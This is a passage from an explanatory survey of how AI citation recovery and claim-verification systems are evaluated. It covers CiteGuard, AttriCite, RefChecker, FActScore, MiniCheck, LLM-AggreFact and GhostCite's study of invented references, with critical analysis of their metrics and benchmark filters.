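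A more convincing case is an excerpt that describes training a system with "behavioral cloning", which means learning to imitate recorded actions, and cites a 1988 paper about a self-driving vehicle. CiteGuard suggested *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001). Either paper could help a reader understand the method, but only the 1988 paper could deserve credit for an idea that existed before 2001.

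*ReCite* also scores substitutes, but with a language model as the judge. Its system decides where a paragraph needs citations and then finds them. The system's F1 is 39.2% when only the paper the author cited counts and 55.1% when the judge may accept another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gains only four points from the same change, so accepting substitutes doesn't raise every score by a similar amount. ReCite interprets its system's 16-point gain as evidence that the system finds papers that logically support the text. However, the judge decided whether a paper was "academically appropriate" from the surrounding text and metadata such as the title and abstract, which can show that a paper is on topic but often not that it supports the particular claim.

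### GPT-4o as a judge of correct citations

CiteGuard tests such a judge directly. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the CiteME excerpts and the papers originally cited in them, and asked whether each paper supported the text. GPT-4o accepted only 16% to 17% of these citations when it was given abstracts, and 36% to 38% when it was given the full text.

The paper also reports a precision of 1.0 for GPT-4o, but Choi and colleagues describe testing only the authors' own citations, all of which count as correct. A test with no wrong pairs cannot produce false positives (wrong citations accepted as correct), so any verifier that accepts at least one pair has a precision of 1.0. A program that accepted everything would also have perfect recall. The paper states that language models can recognise "apparently incorrect citations", but this test, as described, provides no evidence for that.

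The low recall is more informative, although GPT-4o's mistakes don't account for all of it. In one example, the excerpt says that a certain technique is known as "Variational Information Maximization", and the cited paper is *The IM Algorithm: A Variational Approach to Information Maximization*. GPT-4o answered that the reference did not establish the claim. Choi and colleagues attribute this failure to a small difference in terminology, and a specialist would probably agree. But recall more than doubled with the full text, so evidence missing from the abstracts probably explains many of the other rejections.

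Other sentences make claims that the cited paper could not support. For example, a sentence may report that an experiment used behavioral cloning and cite a 1988 paper as the source of the method. That paper cannot confirm that a much later experiment used it. A strict verifier should label the sentence as a whole "not attributable", so a perfect verifier would not reach 100% recall on this test.

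### Search failures and selection failures

When CiteGuard gives a wrong answer, its score doesn't show whether it failed to find the paper the author cited or found it and chose another. Choi and colleagues separate these two failures in their September 2026 work on AttriCite, a small open model for citation recovery. They trained Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, to use CiteGuard's search tools with a limit of five actions. The model made eight attempts at each training passage. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it ended with the cited paper and 0 otherwise, and training made the higher-scoring attempts at each passage more likely.

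The passages come from CiteAlign, a dataset of 7,607 citations from papers at five computer science conferences in 2024 and 2025. The main experiment used 350 of them for training, 60 for choosing the best version of the model and 299 for testing.

A search failure means that the author's paper never appears in the results. A selection failure means that it appears but the model doesn't choose it. A model can choose only a paper that it has found, so

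accuracy = retrieval recall × selection accuracy.

Retrieval recall is the share of attempts in which the author's paper appears, and selection accuracy is the share of those in which the model chooses it. AttriCite went through the 299 test passages three times, for a total of 897 attempts. The published percentages imply that the author's paper appeared in 611 of the 897 attempts (68.1% recall) and that AttriCite chose it in 536 of those 611 (87.7% selection accuracy). The product of the two rates, 59.8%, is the share of all attempts in which AttriCite chose the author's paper.

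| Model | Correct | Search failures | Selection failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 443 | 371 | 83 |
| AttriCite | 536 | 286 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 571 | 261 | 65 |

For all three models, about four in five failures happened during the search. Better choices alone could raise AttriCite's score to 68.1% at most, since it never saw the right paper in the remaining attempts. (The last column includes any attempts that ended in an error after the right paper had appeared.)

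One test passage describes a model's decision to refuse a harmful request as "mediated by a single direction". The untrained Qwen3-4B ended up searching for cognitive psychology and neuroscience, and never found the source, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. AttriCite kept the passage's distinctive words in its query and found it. Another passage mentions AdaFuse, a system that detects body joints from several camera views. Both models found the right paper, but Qwen3-4B chose a different one, about an action-recognition system also called AdaFuse.

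Most failures happen during the search, but rewarding the model for finding the right paper did not clearly help. Choi and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 whenever the author's paper appeared in the search results. With the 350 training passages, accuracy was 52.0% with the bonus and 59.8% without it. With 1,000 passages, the two rewards gave nearly the same accuracy. They tested only one size of bonus, so another might work better.

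Search is also the main difficulty in a broader task. *INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a system a description of an unsolved research problem and asks for up to ten earlier papers that could help solve it. The gold labels are relevant papers cited by a later paper that worked on the problem. For 17% to 56% of the 476 problems, depending on the model, the search results included none of these papers. The best system, Claude Opus 5, recovered at least one of them for 72% of problems, but at least three for only 32% of the problems that had three or more.

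### Papers that the search engine can find

These are the scores on CiteAlign's test passages, averaged over three runs except where the table says otherwise:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.7% |
| AttriCite | 59.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 49.4% |
| Fixed query, no language model | 35.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, one run | 32.8% |

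The fixed query is the first eight words of the passage, leaving out common words such as "the". A program sends it to Semantic Scholar and submits the top result. This works for a surprisingly large share of the passages, more than a third, partly because of how Choi and colleagues filtered the dataset.

For each passage, they made up to three kinds of query from its own words: the first 14 words, the first eight words left after removing common ones, and the words nearest to the citation. They kept the passage only if at least one query returned the cited paper in the top 20 results. The eight-word query is essentially the fixed query from the table, so the filter favored passages on which that query does well.

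The filter makes sense because no system can find a paper that is missing from the search engine. But it also removes passages that describe a paper in very different words from its title and abstract, where a model's ability to write a better query matters most. A filter like this could easily have removed the CiteME excerpt about solving ImageNet with "only local information", for which GPT-4o's first search found nothing relevant.

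CiteME instead leaves out excerpts whose citation GPT-4o could identify from memory, and passages that name a method in the cited paper's title, like the one about AdaFuse. Gemma's 72.0% on CiteAlign is therefore not evidence that it would beat CiteGuard on CiteME, where CiteGuard scored 68.1% with DeepSeek-R1.

CiteAlign also separates training and test data by time, with training passages from papers published in 2024 and test passages from papers published in 2025. A paper that any eligible 2024 passage cites can't be the answer to a test passage, so AttriCite can't score well by repeating answers from its training on this task. Its base model's pretraining might have included the cited papers, but Qwen3-4B without the new training has the same advantage, so the gain of 10.4 points is a fair measure of what that training added. Comparisons with Gemma or GPT-5.4-mini are less clear, because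 their pretraining may have included different papers.

The gain carried over to biomedicine, where AttriCite scored 54.1% on 143 passages about medical imaging and cancer genomics, compared with 42.9% before training. CiteGuard's search tools transferred less well. Choi and colleagues tested them on CiteMulti, a set of 20 biomedical excerpts, 20 physics and mathematics excerpts, and ten long computer science paragraphs with several citations each. Using Kimi-K2, CiteGuard scored 42.6% and CiteAgent 39.6%, a difference of 3 points, compared with 23.5 points on CiteME. On the biomedical excerpts, they scored 28.3% and 26.6%, a difference of one correct answer in 60 attempts.

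### Runs that end in an error

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower than the fixed query, but 154 of its 299 runs ended in an error and only 145 ended with a chosen paper. Its score of 32.8% corresponds to 98 correct answers. If the errors are left out, it was right in 98 of 145 runs, or 67.6%:

(145 ÷ 299) × (98 ÷ 145) = 0.485 × 0.676 = 0.328

Neither percentage is a good measure of how well the model identifies sources. The lower one counts every technical failure as a wrong attribution. The higher one may be too high, because the model may have finished only on the easier passages. The five-action limit makes errors more damaging, since an action in the wrong format still uses up one of the five. Choi and colleagues report the result for completeness but leave Claude Haiku 4.5 out of their comparisons.

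Counting failed runs as wrong makes sense for someone deciding whether to use this exact system, who needs to know how often it returns the right paper. Ding, Shi and colleagues do the same in INSPIRE. But a reader comparing models also needs the number of failed runs, because a better prompt or a more tolerant interface might fix many of them without making the model better at choosing sources.

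### The author's citation as a proxy

In the AttriCite paper, Choi and colleagues defend the author's citation as a proxy, an observable sign of which source a person intended. A program can check it, so the score doesn't depend on a judge like GPT-4o, which rejected most of the correct citations in CiteGuard's test. It also reflects the role of citations in crediting researchers.

Their own audit of 100 test passages shows some limits of the proxy. Reviewers thought that another source could plausibly fit 15 of the passages. They may have missed some, since it is harder to think of an alternative than to recognise one in a list of suggestions. They also recorded how each cited paper related to its passage:

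| Relationship to the passage | Passages |
|---|---:|
| Direct support | 68 |
| Partial support | 5 |
| Background | 20 |
| Related only | 6 |
| Unclear | 1 |

If these passages are typical, a system with a perfect score would return a paper that directly supports the passage only about two-thirds of the time. Authors have good reasons to cite background reading, so the other citations aren't necessarily mistakes. But a chatbot that learned from such citations might attach a background paper to a factual claim that needs evidence.

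Some citations are wrong. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies that compared statements in medical papers with the sources they cited. It estimated that 25.4% of the citations contained an error and that 11.9% contained a major one. Estimates of the total error rate varied widely, the lowest being 6.7%, and the rate in machine learning papers may differ. But when an author has cited the wrong paper, exact matching rewards a system for repeating the mistake.

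Authors' citation habits also matter, especially when a model is rewarded in training for matching their choices. If authors tend to cite famous researchers over lesser-known ones who did the same work, the model can earn more reward by learning that preference. It would then score better on test passages by authors with the same habit, which would look like progress on the benchmark.

One test passage says FlashAttention, a method for speeding up language models, uses GPU memory more efficiently. The author cited *FlashAttention-2: Faster Attention with Better Parallelism and Work Partitioning*. In all three runs, AttriCite and the untrained Qwen3-4B chose the original paper, *FlashAttention: Fast and Memory-Efficient Exact Attention with IO-Awareness*. Choi and colleagues call this a genuine selection error because the passage cites a particular version. But the original paper came first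 and has "memory-efficient" in its title, so it may well be the better citation for that sentence.

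## Checking an answer fact by fact: RefChecker

RefChecker, by Hu and colleagues, checks an answer one claim-triplet at a time to find which fact in a sentence is wrong. Neither AttributionBench nor CiteME shows this. RefChecker is also the name of the benchmark that the researchers built to test the tool.

### One answer, seven triplets

RefChecker uses two models, an extractor and a checker. The extractor receives the question and the answer, and rewrites the answer as triplets. It is instructed to ignore whether the answer is true. The checker then compares each triplet with the reference and replies with one word: "Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction".

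Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Tesla's robot, and it replies: "Optimus, also called the Tesla Bot, is a humanoid robot that Tesla is developing. The company announced it at its AI Day on August 19, 2022." The reference, made up for this example, reads: "Tesla is working on a humanoid robot named Optimus. It announced the project at its AI Day on August 19, 2021." The triplets below follow a worked example in the extractor's prompt, except for the wrong year, 2022.

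| Triplet | Correct label |
|---|---|
| (Optimus, is, humanoid robot) | Entailment |
| (Optimus, under development by, Tesla) | Entailment |
| (Optimus, also known as, Tesla Bot) | Neutral |
| (Tesla, announced, Optimus) | Entailment |
| (Announcement of Optimus, occurred at, AI Day) | Entailment |
| (AI Day, held on, August 19, 2022) | Contradiction |
| (AI Day, organised by, Tesla) | Entailment |

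A program then combines the labels. To compare systems, Hu and colleagues use a "hallucination rate", the share of triplets that are neutral or contradictory. Here it is two out of seven, or 29%. They also use a strict rule that gives the whole answer the worst label of any of its triplets, in this case "contradiction". The robot is in fact called Tesla Bot, so one of the two triplets counted as hallucinations is true but missing from the reference.

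The extractor needs the question because some answers can't be understood without it. In another example from the prompt, the answer to a question about Andre Weiss's time at a university is just "11 years", so the extractor takes the person and the university from the question and puts them in the triplet.

### The benchmark's 300 prompts

The benchmark has 100 prompts in each of three settings. In the table, the neutral column is a share of all triplets, and the contradiction column is an average over answers.

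| Setting | What the model receives | Reference | Triplets | Neutral | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No context | A question | A Wikipedia paragraph with the answer | 3,319 | 55% | 25% |
| Retrieved context | A question and web passages, some irrelevant | The passages | 3,420 | 13% | 13% |
| Accurate context | A text, with a request to summarise it or answer from it | The text | 3,994 | 9% | 6% |

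Seven models answered every prompt, producing 2,100 answers. Six annotators labelled the roughly 11,000 triplets that Claude 2 had extracted from these answers. A second annotator also labelled 23% of the triplets, with 95% agreement.

Contradictions fell from 25% to 13% to 6% across the three settings as the models received better text to work from. Hu and colleagues conclude that context is critical. This is plausible, but the questions also differ between settings, and the last setting includes different tasks. Asking the same questions with and without the text would have separated the effect of the text from the effect of the questions.

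The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary questions. For each setting, the researchers had four models answer 1,000 random examples. One of the four, Falcon-40B, judged which answers contained hallucinations, and the 100 examples with the most went into the benchmark. The final comparison covers these four models and three that had no part in the selection (GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B), so the ranking favors those three, much as CiteME's filter favored models other than GPT-4. Hu and colleagues chose the prompts partly because GPT-3.5 did badly on them, which weakens a result they highlight, that Llama 2 beat GPT-3.5 in every setting.

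### What improved by 6.8 to 26.1 points

According to the abstract, RefChecker beats earlier methods "by 6.8 to 26.1 points". These are points of correlation (multiplied by 100) between a system's hallucination rates and those from human annotators, not percentage points of accuracy.

A system's hallucination rates can correlate perfectly with human ratings and still be wrong. If people find rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in three answers, a system that reports 40%, 50% and 60% has a correlation of 1.

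The table compares RefChecker, using Claude 2 as extractor and GPT-4 as checker, to the best of three earlier methods on each measure. The best earlier method is FacTool in every case except the Pearson correlation in the accurate-context setting, where it is SelfCheckGPT. Accuracy measures how well a method sorts whole answers into those with and without a hallucination.

| Setting | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Accuracy |
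|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No context | 59.8 → 83.7 | 62.6 → 83.0 | 84.9% → 92.7% |
| Retrieved context | 46.4 → 53.1 | 38.7 → 47.9 | 68.4% → 71.4% |
| Accurate context | 40.2 → 61.0 | 32.8 → 59.0 | 72.5% → 82.2% |

The 6.8-point gain was in Pearson correlation when the context was retrieved, and the 26.1-point gain was in Spearman correlation when the context was accurate. Accuracy rose by 3.0 to 9.7 points.

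FacTool used GPT-4 for both extraction and checking, so the fairest comparison is with the version of RefChecker that does the same. That version was 6 to 9 points more accurate than FacTool. The improvement is therefore real, although the human rates are based on triplets and FacTool splits answers differently. The choice of checker also affects accuracy. When a small entailment model replaced GPT-4 as the checker and Claude 2 remained the extractor, RefChecker was slightly less accurate than FacTool in all three settings.

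Later papers repeat the headline result without this detail. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) describes "margins ranging from 6.8 to 26.1 points" and uses Llama 70B as both extractor and checker. It cites a chart in the RefChecker paper for a performance comparison. In the preprint, the chart with that figure number ranks models by how often their own answers contradict the reference, not by how well they check other models' answers.

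### The checkers of 2024

Hu and colleagues also tested the checkers separately on the human-labelled triplets. These are averages over the three settings:

| Checker | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B with a trained classifier | 81.3% | 60.8 |
| AlignScore, a small specialised model | 78.9% | 59.5 |
| RoBERTa, trained on entailment data | 76.6% | 55.9 |
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 59.8 |
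| Claude 2 | 52.0% | 36.6 |

These models are all long out of date, but the gap between the columns still shows how the two measures differ. Macro-F1 gives each of the three labels equal weight, even though neutral and contradictory triplets are rare when the model has a text to work from. With accurate context, about 85% of triplets were entailments, so a program that always answered "Entailment" would have been right more often than GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time. But the program's macro-F1 would have been only about 31, compared with GPT-4's 58.

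The annotators had also removed "bad triplets", which misstated what the answer said, so these scores don't reflect the extractor's mistakes. In a human check of 30 samples, 97% of Claude 2's triplets were faithful to the answer. They covered 94.5% of the answer's facts, so about one fact in eighteen would have gone unchecked.

Claude 2's main problem was that it hardly ever answered "Neutral". Of the 2,622 triplets that people had labelled neutral, it labelled 226 as neutral, 1,830 as contradictory and 566 as entailed. Hu and colleagues suspected that it was using its own knowledge despite instructions not to.

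To test this, they had GPT-4-Turbo replace the subject or object of a triplet with "####" in the reference. The reference should then neither support nor contradict the triplet, so the right answer is "Neutral". For triplets from answers that GPT-3.5 gave with accurate context, Claude 2 answered "Neutral" only 13% of the time and "Entailment" 61% of the time. GPT-4 answered "Neutral" 56% of the time and "Entailment" 37%.

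This is good evidence that both models filled gaps from memory, but it isn't conclusive, because a reader can sometimes guess a hidden word from the rest of the passage. Memory can't easily explain all of Claude 2's errors, either. It labeled 78% of the neutral triplets in the retrieved-context setting contradictory, and it's unlikely that so many of them conflicted with what it had memorized. It may also have treated facts missing from the text as contradicted by it.

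Confusing those two labels doesn't change the hallucination rate, which merges them. With Claude 2 as both extractor and checker, RefChecker classified 92.1% of whole answers correctly in the no-context setting, almost the same as with GPT-4 as the checker. In the same setting, Claude 2 labeled only 43% of single triplets correctly. So a system can find most of the bad answers while giving the wrong reason for many of them.

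### Facts outside the reference

In the no-context setting, 55% of triplets were neutral. The models answered from memory, and the reference was a single paragraph that their prompts didn't include. An answer that added correct background from elsewhere in the same Wikipedia article would get a higher hallucination rate than one that gave only the bare fact. The rate in this setting therefore partly measures how closely an answer keeps to the reference paragraph.

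A longer reference would support more of the true facts, but it could also support false ones. When there were several retrieved passages, annotators labelled a triplet "entailment" if at least one passage supported it, even if another contradicted it, so one mistaken web page was enough for a false claim to get that label.

Omissions don't affect the score. Suppose the article on pelorin, the invented migraine drug, also reported that a third of the people taking it dropped out because of nausea. A chatbot that mentioned only the drop in migraine days would still have a hallucination rate of zero.

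### What doesn't fit in a triplet

A triplet has a subject, a relation and an object, but no fixed place for a date or a condition. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

In the pelorin trial, the comparison with placebo was for the third month. If a chatbot wrote that people on pelorin had half as many migraine days "after a year", an extractor might produce (pelorin group, migraine days compared with placebo group, half as many). That triplet omits "after a year", so the article supports it and the checker can't detect the chatbot's mistake.

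A good extractor can keep the time by giving it its own triplet, as with the date of Tesla's AI Day, but the triplets then depend on each other. Tesla held another AI Day in September 2022, so it isn't clear which event (AI Day, held on, August 19, 2022) is about. Hu and colleagues also mention hallucinations that come from faulty reasoning, which are hard to catch one triplet at a time because each step may look correct.

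### One bad triplet fails the answer

Under the strict rule, an answer passes only if all of its triplets do, so the checker's false alarms add up. If it wrongly rejects a supported triplet with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags an answer with n triplets and no mistakes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported triplets, independently of one another, the chance that it rejects at least one in a fully supported ten-triplet answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For five triplets, about the average in the benchmark, the chance is 23%. To keep false alarms on ten-triplet answers down to 5%, the checker could wrongly reject only about one supported triplet in 200.

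Real errors are not fully independent. A checker that misreads one sentence of the reference may reject three related triplets at once. The errors then fall on fewer answers, so the true figure would probably be below 40%. But the checker will flag more of the same clean answers if a different extractor splits them into more triplets.

The hallucination rate avoids this problem because, with the same checker, a clean answer gets an average rate of 5% however many triplets it has. A strict rule makes more sense when a single error, such as a wrong dose of medicine, would do serious harm and someone has time to check the false alarms.

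### Averaging over facts: FActScore

The best-known method that averages over facts is older than RefChecker. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had language models write short biographies and split them into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. An answer's score is the share of its facts that a chosen knowledge source supports:

f(y) = supported facts in y ÷ all facts in y

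A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over its answers, excluding refusals. The argument for splitting sentences into facts was that a sentence is too large a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Labelling such sentences "partial support" leads annotators to disagree, and rejecting them outright treats a sentence with one error the same as one that is entirely false.

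Annotators checked the facts in biographies of 183 people against English Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. The last column below isn't in the paper. It leaves out facts that annotators marked as irrelevant to the person, which FActScore counts the same way as unsupported facts.

| System | Facts per biography | FActScore | Without irrelevant facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.5% | 49.5% |
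| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| PerplexityAI, with web search | 40.8 | 71.5% | 85.4% |

PerplexityAI lost more points for irrelevant facts than for unsupported ones, mostly because it copied search results that had little to do with the person. Its score of 71.5% therefore doesn't mean that 28.5% of its facts were false. Adjusting for irrelevant facts is too generous to the other two systems, because their irrelevant facts mostly depended on an earlier false one.

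Min and colleagues also looked at 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. For instance, PerplexityAI called the baseball player Eric Hacker "Pitcher of the Year" instead of "Pitcher of the Week". The researchers labeled another seven "page-level contradiction", which usually meant that Wikipedia didn't mention the fact. One such claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. RefChecker would label it neutral, and it may be true.

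Three more were annotators' mistakes. They had marked a claim about the writer Zamfir Arbore's work for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported because Arbore's Wikipedia page doesn't mention it, but the newspaper's page does. The reference was all of Wikipedia, but the result still depended on which page an annotator checked.

FActScore depends on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts are equally important, and the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates all three. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit them fairly well, which is why Min and colleagues chose them. The second assumption is the hardest to accept, because an invented criminal conviction lowers a biography's score as much as a wrong release year for a film. A model can also reduce the effect of either error by adding safe facts about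 nationality and profession.

Like RefChecker, FActScore doesn't penalise omissions. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests, and Min and colleagues suspect that this improved its score.

### Does splitting help the checker?

Smaller units make it easier to see where an error is. Whether they also make the verdicts more accurate is a separate question, on which the studies partly disagree. RefChecker's own experiment gave seven checkers the same answers whole, in sentences, in sub-sentences like FActScore's atomic facts, and in triplets. The strict rule turned the results back into one label per answer. These are macro-F1 scores:

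| Checker | Whole answer | Sentences | Sub-sentences | Triplets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| AlignScore | 46.1 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 57.6 |
| Claude 2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 41.0 |
| Average of all seven | 47.4 | 52.4 | 47.5 | 55.0 |

Hu and colleagues report that checking answers as triplets scores 10 points higher on average than checking them whole, but the seven scores show an average gain of 7.7 points. The gain is close to 10 only if Claude 2 is left out. Most of it comes from splitting answers into sentences, and splitting them further into triplets adds 2.6 points. Some of those 2.6 points may come from the study's design, because the correct labels for whole answers are derived from human labels on triplets. AlignScore, a small model, gained 11.5 points from triplets, and GPT-4 gained 2.9.

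In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) found almost no benefit from splitting sentences further. Their benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combined ten existing datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim, usually one sentence. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 50%.

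In the splitting test, each claim became two to four atomic facts, and the verifier had to accept all of them for the claim to pass. Splitting the claims raised GPT-4's score from 75.3% to 75.6% and the cost of the test from $107 to $212. AlignScore gained 1.1 points. The researchers' own model, MiniCheck-FT5, lost 1.4 points, and an older model, SummaC-CV, lost 3.3.

MiniCheck-FT5 may not need the help because it was already trained to check each part of a claim. To make a training example, Tang and colleagues split a claim into facts and had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact, so that the fact follows only from both together. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all of the sentences. Leaving out one of these sentences gave a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. After training on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an entailment dataset, the 770-million-parameter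 model scored 74.7%. Running it on the whole test set cost $0.24.

One of their examples shows the kind of error that splitting is meant to catch. A summary of an interview states that airlines blame the weather and labor problems, but that experts disagree. In the interview, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labor one. A verifier that reads the sentence as a whole can easily miss this error. After splitting, "experts disagree about the weather" is a separate claim that is plainly wrong.

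### Why the results differ

The verifier's strength is part of the explanation. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no consistent benefit from splitting across verifiers and text lengths. In its own experiments, a verifier's confidence closely tracked its accuracy across several datasets and degrees of splitting. The method therefore trains the splitter, without human labels, to produce pieces that the verifier can judge confidently. Its weakness is that some verifiers are confident for bad reasons, as Claude 2 may have been when it judged from memory.

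The effect of splitting a claim into sub-claims also depends on the evidence supplied. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compared checking claims whole with checking their sub-claims. On PHEMEPlus, a dataset of rumours, splitting raised F1 by 0.06 (on a 0–1 scale) when each sub-claim came with evidence chosen for it, but made almost no difference when every sub-claim came with the same evidence as the whole claim. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, adding unreliable sub-claims lowered macro-F1 by 0.07.

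RefChecker gives the checker the same reference for every triplet. With that arrangement, splitting made almost no difference on PHEMEPlus, which fits the small gain RefChecker gets from checking triplets instead of sentences. Splitting should be more useful when a system has to search for evidence, because a query about one fact can find a page that a query about the whole sentence would miss. Tang and colleagues make the same exception for retrieval.

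Splitting an answer into claims can also go wrong. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein that becomes two claims, one about special relativity and another that begins "He received the Nobel Prize". A checker needs the first claim to know who "He" is. CREDENCE's program detects the pronoun and replaces it with the name. It also looks for claims that still contain several statements, and for near-duplicates, which would make one fact count twice in an average like FActScore's. A claim does not have to be faithful to the original sentence to pass, so a clear, self-contained claim that the sentence never made could get through.

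Splitting too little is also a problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which trains a splitter to improve the verifier's accuracy, found a recurring error in which a claim with several parts stayed whole and the verifier accepted it even though the evidence supported only some of those parts.

### How current verifiers do

LLM-AggreFact is still in use, and the project added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, after the original paper came out. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains that the scores concern only whether a given text supports a claim. They don't measure how well a model recalls facts from memory, which is closer to what FActScore tests.

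*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the leaderboard's top five systems as of November 15, 2026, with balanced accuracy between 78.5% and 79.5%. All five are "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. The GauntletScore system, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, scored 79.5%, with a 95% interval from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the leading systems are too close together to rank.

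The first column of scores below shows averages over only the ten original datasets, so that the 2024 results can be compared with later ones. The figures for Qwen3-32B, an open model, come from *HalluGuard* (2025).

| Verifier | Year | Ten datasets | News summaries (CNN) | Wikipedia citations (WiCE) | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 2024 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 75.3 | 66.7 | 80.4 | 59.2 |
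| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 76.7 | 69.1 | 80.6 | 60.2 |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 78.4 | 67.6 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 78.7 | 76.5 | 81.9 | 60.0 |

The average score rose by only about three points from GPT-4 to the best verifiers of late 2026. Language models improved far more than that over the same period, so doubtful labels are probably holding the scores down. Scores on ExpertQA, whose labels are also unreliable in AttributionBench, have barely moved from 59 or 60.

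GauntletScore is another recent test of splitting claims into parts. Two decision models ("Reader A" and "Reader B") check each part, usually along with a third, general-purpose model. GauntletScore accepts a claim only if all of its parts hold. Averaged over the eleven datasets, it rejected 77% of unsupported claims, compared with 67% for Reader A alone judging whole claims. But it accepted only 82% of supported claims, compared with Reader A's 89%.

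Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the text. The CNN claims are summaries of several sentences, most of them correct apart from one detail. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported ones, and Reader A caught 21. On WiCE, where the claims are single sentences from Wikipedia, GauntletScore accepted 71% of supported claims and Reader A accepted 88%. In a sample of WiCE errors, GauntletScore had often rejected a fair paraphrase or a claim with one trivial detail missing. AI agents read that sample, and no person checked their work.

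On a sample of 2,992 claims, the third model scored 79.6% by itself, reading each claim whole, and the full system scored 80.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. On the sampled CNN claims, the scores were 75.0% and 77.1%. So a strong model that reads the claim once does about as well as the full system, which matches what Tang and colleagues found for GPT-4. Splitting the claim is still useful because it records which part failed.

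The 5% false alarm rate in the earlier calculation looks optimistic. On RAGTruth, the largest of the eleven datasets, Reader A wrongly rejected 7.3% of supported claims and GauntletScore 15.1%. Under a strict rule, and assuming independent errors, Reader A would flag about 53% of clean ten-claim answers and GauntletScore about 81%. Some of those rejections may be correct because the human label was wrong, but a great many labels would have to be wrong to bring either figure down to a level a busy reader would tolerate.

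## Citations that models write themselves: existence, relevance and support

AttributionBench, CiteME and RefChecker all start from a real source. When a chatbot writes its own citations, however, the paper it names may not exist, the link may not open, or the page may be unrelated to the sentence that cites it.

### References to papers that don't exist

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models released between December 2024 and September 2025 for references in 40 areas of computer science. They requested 10, 20 or 30 references per prompt, in a fixed format. Of the 331,809 references the researchers could extract, 50.3% were invalid, meaning an automated lookup found no paper with a closely matching title.

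| Model | Invalid references |
|---|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 94.9% |

Asking a model for 30 references on a broad topic, with no argument for them to support, pushes it to fill the list somehow. Xu, Qiu and colleagues therefore describe the rates as a controlled baseline rather than an estimate of those in ordinary use.

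The share of invalid references rose from 27.6% among those dated 2000 to 98.75% among those dated 2025. The models' training data can have included few papers from 2025, so the models had little to recall. Half of the runs had online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, but this made no consistent difference. A model that searched should have found plenty of papers from 2025, so the models probably made little use of the search option.

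*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found lower rates of invented references in a March 2026 audit of ten models, from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini probably doesn't know the literature much better than GPT-5, which invented half of its references in GhostCite, so how references are requested and checked probably matters about as much as which model writes them.

### How a lookup flags a fake

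The lookup in GhostCite is a program called CiteVerifier. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the reference into title, authors, venue and year.
2. It searches for the title in its own earlier results, then in academic databases, including Google Scholar, and then on the open web.
3. If nothing matches, a language model rereads the original reference, in case the first step garbled it, and the search starts again.
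4. It compares the title with the closest one found, by counting single-character edits. A similarity above 0.9 makes the reference valid. In a long title, that allows a difference of one or two words.

Since only the title counts, a reference with a real title and invented authors passes. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold and also ignores authors, venue and year, because models often get these details wrong for real papers. It searches only Crossref, a registry of publications, so a real paper missing from Crossref counts as invented.

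It is reasonable for lookups that check whether a cited paper exists to tolerate wrong details. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote bibliography entries for 931 real papers, with web search on and the title in the prompt. Only 50.9% of the entries had every field right, so a lookup that required a perfect match would classify the rest as fake.

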